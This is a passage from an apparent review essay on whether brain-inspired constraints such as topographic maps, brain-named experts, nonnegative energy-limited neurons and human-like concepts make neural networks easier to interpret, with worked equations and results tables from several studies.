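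Even when the patches are real, the layout may add little for someone with full access to the network. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) compares a topographic model with an ordinary one trained on the same data. Selective units formed large patches in the topographic model and a "salt-and-pepper" scatter in the ordinary one, but a computer can list scattered units as easily as clustered ones. Patches matter more to neuroscientists, whose electrodes and scanners sample one place at a time.

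Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, measured interpretability directly in image-recognition networks trained with a penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring units. Single neurons became no more selective for one type of image (0.236 against 0.234, on a scale from 0 to 1), but groups of units gained influence over the output. The researchers copied the activations of the 16 units most active for a type of image, such as one breed of dog, into the network's run on a different image. With the strongest penalty, this changed the output 2.79 times as much as copying 16 random units did, compared with 1.68 times in the ordinary network. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

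Ranka and colleagues call these groups "topographic clusters", but chose the units by activity, not position. The units in a group were on average 9.95 grid steps apart, compared with 10.62 for units picked at random. Whatever concentrated the influence in these groups therefore did not make it much easier to find by looking at the map.

The loss of accuracy depends on how strongly researchers impose the map. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) report a 3% drop in image recognition accuracy with their method, compared with 6% for an earlier one. At their method's strongest setting, the drop was 25%.

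### Why a brain might be readable as a system

Some people who find single neurons hopelessly hard to interpret still think whole brains are easier to interpret than artificial networks, because a brain's modules are in the same place from one brain to another. The substantia nigra, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, has the same location and much the same function in everyone, and in many other species, so a map of one brain helps researchers interpret others.

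Brains also have a limited ability to rewire themselves. Someone whose fear shows up on implanted electrodes might learn to feel less afraid, but probably could not hide the same fear by moving it to another part of the brain. In an artificial network, training can put a function in almost any layer, duplicate it or spread it out. If an AI system had modules as fixed as a brain's, developers could monitor a module without worrying that its function would move elsewhere.

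One objection is that an artificial network's wiring is also fixed, yet training changes what each part does by changing only the strengths of the connections. Fixed wiring in the cortex may therefore not prevent similar changes there. Another objection is that knowing where a function is located does not explain how it works.

The argument is still good for monitoring, but it depends on modules being arranged the same way each time a network is trained, which a wiring penalty does not guarantee. Liu and colleagues got different arrangements when they trained the modular-addition network from different random starting weights, so a reader would have to make a new map for each network. Even changing the starting weights by about one part in a million altered some of the final connections.

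### Experts named after brain networks

Another approach is to decide in advance what each module should do. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, made four copies of every layer in a pretrained language model and trained each copy, called an expert, to resemble a network in the human brain:

- The language expert corresponds to regions that respond to words and sentences.
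- The logic expert corresponds to the multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task.
- The social expert corresponds to regions that people use to think about other people's beliefs and intentions.
- The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active during memory and imagination.

A small added network, the router, sends each token to one expert in each layer. To give the experts their roles, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every sentence in about 3,000 worked answers with one of the four names. They trained the experts on the labelled sentences, then trained the router to choose among the experts. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels.

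The experts largely kept their roles during this last stage, which is some evidence that such modules can be stable. But nothing in the training pushed them to change. A harder test would be to penalise the model for using the logic expert on mathematics, then check whether the social expert took over that work while still being labelled "social".

The resulting models matched or outperformed comparable models without the brain-like roles. However, the method would work in much the same way with experts for law, cooking and chemistry. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their models with a version that had experts but no assigned roles. A version with four roles unrelated to the brain would show whether the resemblance to the brain contributes anything.

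### Does a module's label predict what it does?

Removing an expert is a good way to test whether its name is accurate, because the name implies which abilities should suffer. Without the logic expert, the models did much worse on two mathematics benchmarks, as expected. Removing the social expert slightly improved their performance in mathematics.

The language expert matches the human brain less well. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that damage to the language network in people can leave general reasoning intact. In their models, removing the language expert caused large drops on every benchmark, including mathematics. This may be because the models have to read each problem in words, and their early layers rely heavily on that expert. Still, a prediction about mathematics based on the human brain would have been wrong.

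The researchers also tried localisers, the tests that neuroscientists use to find these networks in a person's brain. The language localiser, for example, compares responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. The multiple demand localiser correctly picked out the logic expert. The language localiser mainly picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The localiser for social reasoning was poor at finding the social expert, though it used only ten pairs of texts and worked better in the larger model.

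Labels for experts are less reliable when they are based only on which experts the router chooses. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examines Command A+, a language model that was not trained to match brain networks and has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts in each layer. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria recorded which experts the router favoured for mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and named a family of 16 experts after each. They then switched off one family at a time. A family counted as a module if switching it off harmed its own subject more than switching off random experts did, and harmed every other subject at most a third as much as its own.

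Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text (roughly, the number of options for each token) from 8.2 to 49 and harmed performance on the other languages much less. Spanish and mathematics would also have passed under a looser statistical rule. The same method found the separate language and task experts that other researchers had reported in a different model, so it can detect modules when they exist.

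Switching off the code family of experts made the text of programming problems much harder for the model to predict, but had no measurable effect on how many of 60 such problems it solved. Sixty problems are too few to rule out a small effect. Even so, although "code" fairly described the text these experts processed, it was a poor guide to which abilities the model would lose without them.

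## Nonnegative, energy-limited neurons that each track one variable

AlKhamissi and colleagues assigned each expert a role before training, but neurons in brains often specialise without assigned roles. In rodents, grid cells fire at regularly spaced places regardless of nearby objects, while object-vector cells fire at a particular distance and direction from an object. Researchers call a code disentangled if each neuron tracks at most one underlying variable. Such a code suits a human reader because each neuron needs only one label.

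Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, trace this specialisation to two constraints on biological neurons: firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy. They prove that in simple networks, the nonnegative code that uses the least energy is disentangled, with each neuron tracking one variable. This is the strongest theoretical case that a biological property makes a system interpretable, because the result doesn't depend on a designer's labels or on the network being small.

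### Why mixing costs energy

The first theorem concerns a set of independent factors, such as an animal's position and its distance from food. Each factor has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and ranges from −a to a. If e is the list of factors, the neurons' activities are:

z = Me + b

Each row of M contains one neuron's weights, and b contains the biases, constants added to keep the activities from falling below zero. The network's energy is the average squared activity, summed over all the neurons. The neurons' variances must add up to a fixed amount, C, because otherwise the network could save energy by setting every activity to zero. The theorem is that in every minimum-energy code, each neuron has at most one nonzero weight.

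The reason is the bias. Independent factors sometimes reach their worst values at the same moment, so a neuron that mixes them needs a bias large enough for all of them at once. With the smallest biases that work, the total energy is:

E‖z‖² = (1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σ |M_jk| |M_jl|

The sum covers every neuron j and every pair of different factors k and l. The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only if no neuron has weights on two factors.

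Suppose there are two factors, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that a is 1 and σ² is 1/3. One pair of neurons mixes them:

z₁ = 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + 1.4

z₂ = 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ + 1.4

The other pair has one neuron for each factor, e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1.

| Pair | Bias of each neuron | Energy of each neuron | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1.4 | 0.33 + 1.4² = 2.29 | 4.59 |
| Pure | 1.0 | 0.33 + 1.0² = 1.33 | 2.67 |

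Both pairs carry the same information, since either one determines the two factors exactly. If activity could be negative, neither pair would need a bias and both would use the same energy, 0.67, so minimizing energy would not favor the readable pair.

### A correction to the second theorem

In the first theorem, the network has direct access to the factors. In the second, it receives only a mixture of them, x = De, and must be able to reconstruct that mixture from its neurons. The second theorem assumes that the columns of D are orthogonal and equally long, and that the total size of the read-out weights is fixed. Under these assumptions, the code that uses the least energy is again disentangled.

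The published version of this theorem was false as stated. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, and Whittington and colleagues have since added the missing assumption that each neuron's activity is a linear function of the factors. Their counterexample shows why it is needed. Take the same two factors and define:

u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2

Four neurons carry the positive and negative parts of u and v: max(u, 0), max(−u, 0), max(v, 0) and max(−v, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives u, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives v, so the network can reconstruct its input without biases. Every neuron depends on both factors, yet the total energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with read-out weights of the same size.

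Four neurons that carried the positive and negative parts of e₁ and e₂ themselves would also use 2/3, so in this case the constraints favour neither mixing nor readable neurons. The formula max(u, 0) also defines the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of artificial neuron, so the theorem cannot guarantee that a network of ReLUs will be disentangled. The evidence for such networks comes from experiments.

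### What trained networks did

Whittington and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of six independent variables. They kept activity nonnegative and penalised both activity and large weights. Without the penalty on weights, a network could shrink its activity and compensate with larger read-out weights. With all these constraints, the networks developed a separate group of neurons for each variable. Removing any one constraint produced neurons that mixed variables.

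The same happened in every layer of a network with five hidden layers, as long as the inputs were linear mixtures of the variables. When the researchers cubed the inputs, neurons in the early layers still mixed the variables, and only the later layers separated them. They suggest that a layer can separate the variables only after earlier layers have undone the nonlinearity. If so, the neurons in an image network that most clearly track one variable should be near the output.

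A harder test used Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated images that differ in six ways, such as object colour and shape. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, and scored them by the mutual information gap, the measure on which Wang's NCPs had done well. Their networks were competitive with methods designed for disentanglement, and often better, and still reconstructed the images accurately. Adding a ReLU also improved the scores of an existing method. Nobody tried to interpret these networks, but someone who knew what one of the numbers represented could change it and see whether only that aspect of the image changed.

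### Sparsity is a different constraint

The researchers tested whether sparsity was the real cause, since ReLUs also make activity sparse by outputting zero much of the time. They penalised the sum of the neurons' absolute activities, a standard way to encourage sparsity, but this did not disentangle the factors at any penalty strength they tried.

In the two-factor example without biases, a pure pair of neurons has an average total absolute activity of 1.00. A pair that mixes the factors equally has 0.94, because the factors often partly cancel out. A sparsity penalty therefore slightly favours the mixed pair.

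Penalising the weights to leave fewer connections did not help either, although the same kind of penalty made circuits much easier to isolate in Nainani's experiments with digit recognition. Having few connections makes a network readable in a different way from having neurons that each track one variable, and a network can have either property without the other.

Categories are an exception. If an image shows exactly one of six animals, the six possibilities cannot vary independently. Whittington and colleagues prove that nonnegativity and energy limits favour a separate neuron for each category, and in their simulations a sparsity penalty did the same. Many concepts in text are more like categories than like positions on a scale, since a sentence either mentions Paris or doesn't, and most don't. This may partly explain why sparse autoencoders work on language models.

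### Missing corners

The theorems assume that the factors are independent, but real variables rarely are. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that the theory requires less than independence. The main requirement is that the variables can reach their extreme values in every combination, so that a graph of two variables has data at all four corners of a rectangle.

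Suppose two uncorrelated variables range from −1 to 1, and a neuron adds them together. If both can be −1 at once, the neuron needs a bias of 2 to stay nonnegative. Its squared bias is 4, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate neurons, so separate neurons use less energy. If the variables are never both close to −1 and their sum never falls below −1.2, the squared bias is only 1.44, and the mixed neuron uses less energy.

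The general condition also allows for correlations. The cheapest linear code is disentangled if and only if, for every possible set of weights w on two or more variables:

(min w·s)² + Σ w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ (w_j min s_j)²

Here s is the list of variables, each shifted to have a mean of zero and with its sign chosen so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. The first sum covers pairs of different variables, and the angle brackets denote an average over the data. The left side reflects the energy used by one mixed neuron, and the right side reflects the energy used by separate neurons. This condition can be very sensitive to the data. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from separate neurons to mixed ones.

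The pattern also appeared in networks that the mathematics doesn't cover. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. Its hidden neurons kept the two answers separate when all combinations of region and position occurred. Removing combinations from the corners caused much more mixing than introducing correlations that left the corners in place. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not cause mixing.

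Dorrell and colleagues use this idea to explain why two experiments on rodents gave different results. In one, grid cells shifted their firing towards rewarded places, and in the other they did not. According to Whittington and colleagues, the animals whose grid cells shifted had been running the same routes between rewards rather than exploring freely, so location and reward no longer varied separately. A model trained with objects in fixed places developed cells with similarly warped firing patterns.

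How easily someone can read a network therefore depends on its training data as well as the constraints. The gardener's controller might have no training data from bone-dry soil during heavy rain, and that gap could be enough to make mixing the two readings in one neuron take less energy than keeping them separate. The same design trained on data from another climate might have a separate neuron for each reading.

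### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Some biological neurons respond to combinations of task variables, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. The best-known examples come from the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and flexible decisions. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and others argued that such neurons are useful because they make complicated decisions easy to read out.

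Suppose a monkey should press a lever if it sees a light or hears a tone, but not if both happen. If one neuron signals the light (L) and another signals the tone (T), no weighted sum of the two is high only when the monkey should press. Adding a third neuron (B) that fires only when both are present solves this, because L + T − 2B is high in exactly those cases. A large population of neurons that respond to varied mixtures of signals would allow many such rules without changing the neurons themselves.

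The theory of economical codes doesn't predict this, because it favours codes that use little energy, regardless of how easy they make new decisions. Whittington and colleagues doubt that mixed selectivity is the general rule in these areas, since other recordings have found separate groups of neurons for different variables or tasks. They suggest that an animal trained heavily on a few types of trial may learn to recognise each type as a whole, while an animal that must handle new combinations benefits more from separate neurons. Dorrell and colleagues add that some mixing could arise because certain combinations of extreme values of the variables never occur in the task.

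The brain also uses mixed codes where these are useful. The fruit fly's Kenyon cells combine smell signals almost at random, and some cells in the rodent hippocampus respond to a particular object in a particular place, which may help the animal form memories quickly. An AI system that copied the brain more faithfully would probably copy these cells too, and they are harder to label than grid cells.

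### Which biological details matter?

In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) extend the argument to the whole brain. They contend that a few biological details strongly influence which algorithms the brain uses and how its neurons carry them out, while most only support whatever algorithm is running. They compare this with a computer, in which limited memory determines which programs can run but the chemical treatment of the silicon, though essential, does not.

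The few important details break symmetries, which are changes to a network's neurons that leave its computation the same:

- Scale: halving a neuron's activity and doubling its output weights makes no difference to the result. Limits on energy favour one balance between the two.
- Rotation: the mixed pair with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 is a rotated version of the pure pair. Nonnegative firing, together with economy, favours the pure one.
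- Permutation: two neurons can swap places if they keep their connections. Differences between cell types, and the cost of long wiring, give particular neurons particular places.

Once these symmetries are broken, single neurons can show which algorithm a network uses. Whittington and Dorrell illustrate this with a network that sorts four points into two classes. It can either combine two of the inputs, which requires a nonlinear calculation, or use a third input that separates the classes by some margin. The network uses the third input and needs only two hidden neurons if the margin is large, but devotes a neuron to each of the four points if it is small. The two solutions have different energy costs, and the hidden neurons show which one the network has learned.

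With some reluctance, Whittington and Dorrell also name biological details that probably matter less, including spikes, ion channels, dendrites, the rules by which synapses change, and oscillations. They allow for exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the exact timing of spikes. If they are right, builders should not expect imitating these features to make AI systems more interpretable.

They conclude that the brain may be more interpretable than people often think, but they call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Testing it requires knowing both what a brain area computes and which algorithm it uses, and researchers studying vision often know neither. The paper's best examples come from areas such as the hippocampus. These examples may also be a biased sample, because grid cells became famous partly for being easy to describe.

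### A language model with positive, sparse neurons

The Dragon Hatchling, from the company Pathway, is a language model with some of these properties. Its neurons' activations are never negative and are mostly zero. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes it as biologically plausible and designed for interpretability. With 10 million to 1 billion parameters, it performed about as well on language and translation as transformers (the standard type of language model) of the same size that used the older GPT-2 design.

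The model stores its short-term memory in the connections between neurons, which it strengthens as it processes text. If activity Y in neuron i leads to activity X in neuron j, the connection between them grows by Y × X. This follows the Hebbian rule from neuroscience, often summarized as "neurons that fire together wire together." Researchers can therefore inspect which connections a passage has strengthened, as well as which neurons are active.

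In a model trained on translated speeches from the European Parliament, the researchers found one connection that strengthened when the text mentioned a currency and another that strengthened when it mentioned a country. The currency connection responded to both "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling". To test this connection, they generated 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. Across all 2,500 pairings of a currency sentence with a politics sentence, the connection was stronger for the currency sentence about 95% of the time.

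This is good evidence that the currency connection is real, but weak evidence about the rest of the model. The researchers searched for connections that separated sentences with a concept from sentences without it, and a Dragon Hatchling with 24 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, enough for about a billion pairs. A few clear examples among so many don't show that a typical connection has a clear meaning. The test also left out sentences about prices or banks, which might have activated the currency connection too. It covered only the Dragon Hatchling, so it cannot show that the design is easier to interpret than an ordinary transformer.

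Sparse activity also leaves many neurons to interpret. In a model with 65,536 neurons, about 4% to 7.5% of the second layer's neurons were active while it processed a new eight-letter word. When the word was repeated, about 2.5% were active, which is still more than 1,600 neurons.

Another experiment tested whether the model's parts were separate enough to combine. Kosowski and colleagues trained one copy of a model on French and another on Portuguese, then joined their neurons into a larger model without further training. The larger model still translated well into English, with a prediction error of 0.40 from French, compared with 0.36 for the French specialist. But when translating from English into French, the error rose from 0.31 to 0.77, and the model mixed French, Spanish and Portuguese words. The neurons were evidently not independent enough to combine this simply, although the researchers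 also averaged the two models' word representations, which may have caused some of the confusion.

### Ordinary neurons as the comparison

Ordinary language models have meanwhile become easier to interpret without any attempt to imitate the brain. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

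Cammarata attributes a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs to new branches that it grows during training. One neuron began by detecting the letter pair "iy", came to detect "diy", and then detected "do it yourself", in which the two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. When a network has too few neurons, it uses broader concepts, such as a single neuron for cars instead of one for each kind of car. On this account, a small network can be readable and still make coarse distinctions.

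A neuron's effect on the output can also reveal that it has a single function. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that responds to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description based on when the neuron fires did not include the name. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

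Such neurons have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

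Ordinary models are also sparse in a practical sense. In another Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They left one always-active part of the model untouched. With that part included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. In two other models that route text to different experts, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the routing.

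A more basic doubt is that a description could predict a neuron well on ordinary text but fail on inputs nobody has tried. This matters because part of the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. It is also unclear whether the methods work on leading laboratories' models, whose designs are not public. Both doubts apply equally to the Dragon Hatchling's currency connection and to the disentangled networks trained on Shapes3D.

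### Is the useful constraint biological?

Nonnegativity and economy are not unique to biological neurons. Dorrell and colleagues note that machine learning has close equivalents in ReLUs and in weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Statisticians have also used nonnegativity in methods that don't involve neurons. Nonnegative matrix factorisation, which describes data as a sum of parts, tends to break images into local pieces because the parts cannot cancel each other out.

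Nonnegativity isn't enough by itself either. The image network InceptionV1 already used ReLUs, yet researchers had found its last layer almost unreadable. The version Cammarata could read differed in other parts of the architecture.

Strict nonnegativity doesn't seem to be necessary either. The neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied multiply two signals, so their activations can be negative, and strong activations of either sign matter. But the 90% estimate counts the two signs separately, which in effect treats each neuron as a pair of nonnegative ones, like max(u, 0) and max(−u, 0) in the counterexample. The theory may therefore still help explain why each half is readable.

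Of these ingredients, ordinary networks most often lack the penalty on activity, which Whittington and colleagues say machine-learning researchers use less than penalties on weights. An engineer could add it to a standard transformer in a line or two of code, without giving the model spikes, columns or a worm's wiring.

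## Whether human-like thinking gives concepts that people can read

A neuron that tracks a single variable is easy to label only if people have a word for that variable. Limits on energy and firing rates can lead neurons to track separate variables, but those variables may be unfamiliar to people. A system that divided up the world as people do would avoid this problem by using concepts people already have, such as "handle", "tree" or "promise". It would resemble people in how it thinks, even if its units, wiring and learning rule did not resemble the brain's.

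Researchers measure part of this resemblance as representational alignment, the degree to which things that people judge to be similar also have similar representations in a model. If people consider a lizard more like a snake than a fern, a model matches that judgment when its activations for the lizard are closer to those for the snake than to those for the fern. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews such comparisons and notes that better performance does not guarantee better alignment. Researchers hope that models that match people's judgments more often also have internals that are easier to understand.

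### Why an AI system might share human concepts

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that concepts come from the structure of the world. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that a short summary of most physical systems is enough to predict their effects on distant things, and that human concepts are such summaries. For example, predicting whether a ball will break a window requires knowing its mass and speed but not the position of every molecule. Under the hypothesis, many different kinds of mind will also learn roughly the same summaries.

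In 2023, Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed deliberately building systems that reason in steps like a person's and have roughly human strengths and weaknesses. The aim of this plan, called cognitive emulation, was to let users predict what a system could do and follow how it reached an answer. The company wanted to minimize what it called "magic", the parts of a system that nobody understands. But if a language model carries out each step, users may be able to follow the steps easily without understanding what happens within them. Builders would also need to know how people think, which people cannot reliably report themselves.

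Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, expects readability to depend on how capable a model is. evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described his conjecture after long discussions with him, and Olah called the account pretty accurate. (The username belongs to Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher.) The conjecture is a curve that falls, rises and falls again:

- Very simple models, such as a linear regression with a few coefficients, are easy to read.
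- Somewhat more capable models are confusing, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled ones.
- Concepts become crisper as models approach human performance.
- Beyond that level, concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

The evidence at the time was mainly that InceptionV1 seemed easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network.

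Only cognitive emulation gives builders a reason to imitate human thinking. If Wentworth is right, a system can acquire human concepts by learning about the same world as people do, and if Olah is right, it can do so by becoming good enough at its task.

### What a shared concept guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the natural abstraction hypothesis into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the two with a latent variable, and the agents' latent variables may differ. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

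- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observable is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty.

Temperature is an example. Two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be measured in either one. Once someone knows the temperature, the molecules in one portion give no further information about the molecules in the other.

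Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of any variable Bob uses to explain the connection. This is because Bob's variable must capture everything the two portions have in common, and that includes the temperature, since either portion reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural variables have this guarantee. Both results still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

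This result is encouraging for translation between minds, but it doesn't guarantee that one agent's variables will be readable to another. Bob may use X₁ itself as his variable, and the proof of the converse relies on this. In the gas example, his variable would then be a list of the positions and speeds of all the molecules in the first portion. Alice could calculate the temperature from this list, but no single number in it would be the temperature, and someone who didn't already have the concept would see only positions and speeds. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but people often want to interpret a system because it predicts better than they do.

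### Which concepts are likely to be shared?

Some human concepts seem more natural than others. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice also depends on human instincts and therefore on the accidents of evolution. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists misread this concept, even though they had the same kind of brain as the navigators. They thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary.

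Wentworth replied that people need not all use the same natural abstractions. For example, islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow cannot have slightly different ones. This would explain how a child can learn a word from a few examples. It would also help a person read an AI system, but only with concepts that the person and the system share.

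Language models show a similar difference between concrete and abstract concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) compares human taxonomies with the way models organise concepts. The two matched better for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition, perhaps because physical things have attributes that people can perceive, such as shape and habitat. Many concepts that matter for safety, such as deception and consent, are abstract.

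There is also evidence that separately trained models converge on some of the same concepts. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same text or images through pairs of models and looked for neurons that were each other's closest match. Untrained networks had very few matched neurons. In trained networks, the number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matched ones, so their share of the total would fall by about 60%.

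The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. This fits Olah's idea that more capable models have crisper concepts, but only for a shrinking share of the neurons. A neuron that two models share may not represent a concept that people have, since both models may have learned the same unfamiliar pattern.

### Having a concept and knowing where it is

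A system could have human concepts and still be hard to read. In a later review of evhub's post, Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of humans, who easily understand each other's concepts even though neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of the brain.

Brain decoding, which tries to work out what someone is perceiving or thinking from their brain activity, shows that even human concepts can be hard to read. In a 2011 experiment by Svetlana Shinkareva and others, participants saw the names and line drawings of tools and dwellings. The researchers trained a classifier on the brain activity evoked by the drawings, and it could then identify which category a person was reading about from the activity evoked by the words. Training on words also worked for drawings. In a harder test, they trained the classifier on word data from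 all but one participant and applied it to the remaining person's responses to drawings. This worked reliably for eight of the 12 participants. The other four presumably also knew the difference between tools and dwellings, but the classifier couldn't reliably detect it in their brain activity.

Later decoders can do much more, but they still need training on each person. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reconstructed the gist of stories that people were hearing in a scanner. They first had to record about 16 hours of each person's brain activity. Decoders trained on other people's recordings did barely better than chance.

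Some of this difficulty comes from the blurring in brain scans and would disappear in an artificial network, where researchers can record every unit exactly. They might still need a decoder, though. If a network spreads a concept over thousands of units, someone has to find the right combination, usually by training a classifier on examples they have labelled. This procedure finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. It can also find concepts that the network never uses, just as Alice could calculate a temperature from Bob's list of molecules even if Bob never did.

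### Asking people to point and describe

Researchers have to test models on people to learn whether human-like ones are easier to read. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine image models on more than 1,900 people. They showed participants images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Newer and larger models were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and neither were models whose decisions were more like people's. These results count against both the rising part of Olah's curve and the idea that human-like behaviour makes units easier to read.

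However, the test had a flaw. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it for two of the models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones from the middle of the ranking. Participants should then have scored 50% by guessing. They scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for the other, apparently because they could rule out an image that resembled the weakly activating examples. The order of the two models reversed when their original scores were measured from these baselines.

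Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that cannot be solved by elimination and applied them to six vision transformers, image models with the same basic design as most language models. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, meant as starting points for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from each model's final representation. For each of 559 varied images, they tested the three features that mattered most for classifying it.

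For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activated it as strongly as possible, nine photographs that also activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the describing task, they briefly described the feature in writing and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

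The pointing score depends on how the clicked spot ranks in the new photograph's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and m the share with a value no higher than the average. If p is at least m, the score is:

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

Suppose 70% of the pixels are at or below the average activity and someone clicks on a spot that ranks above 91% of them. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.85. A click on a spot of average activity always scores 0.5, which makes concentrated and diffuse features comparable.

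The researchers scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is how well a description matches the relevant parts of the nine photographs, according to a separate copy of CLIP. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of a feature are. In the table below, the last two columns show how often each model matched people's similarity judgments. They come from an extended abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

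| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Broad similarity | Fine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 50.6% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 41.9% | 86.8% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 43.3% | 87.8% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 50.7% | 83.5% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 40.8% | 85.1% |

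ViT-B, about the same size as the four foundation models, beat all of them on all three measures. CLIP is an awkward judge of itself and its rivals, but with six other judges, ViT-B also came first among the models of this size and SigLIP came last. People's confidence was again a poor guide, since they were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement.

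### What went with readability

The researchers then looked for properties that rose and fell with these scores across the six models:

| Property of the model | Correlation with pointing | Correlation with plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Broad similarity judgments (THINGS dataset) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Broad similarity judgments (Levels dataset) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity judgments (Levels dataset) | 0.20 | 0.26 |
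| Fine similarity judgments (NIGHTS dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Attention to the same parts of an image as people | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy in classifying images | −0.48 | −0.60 |

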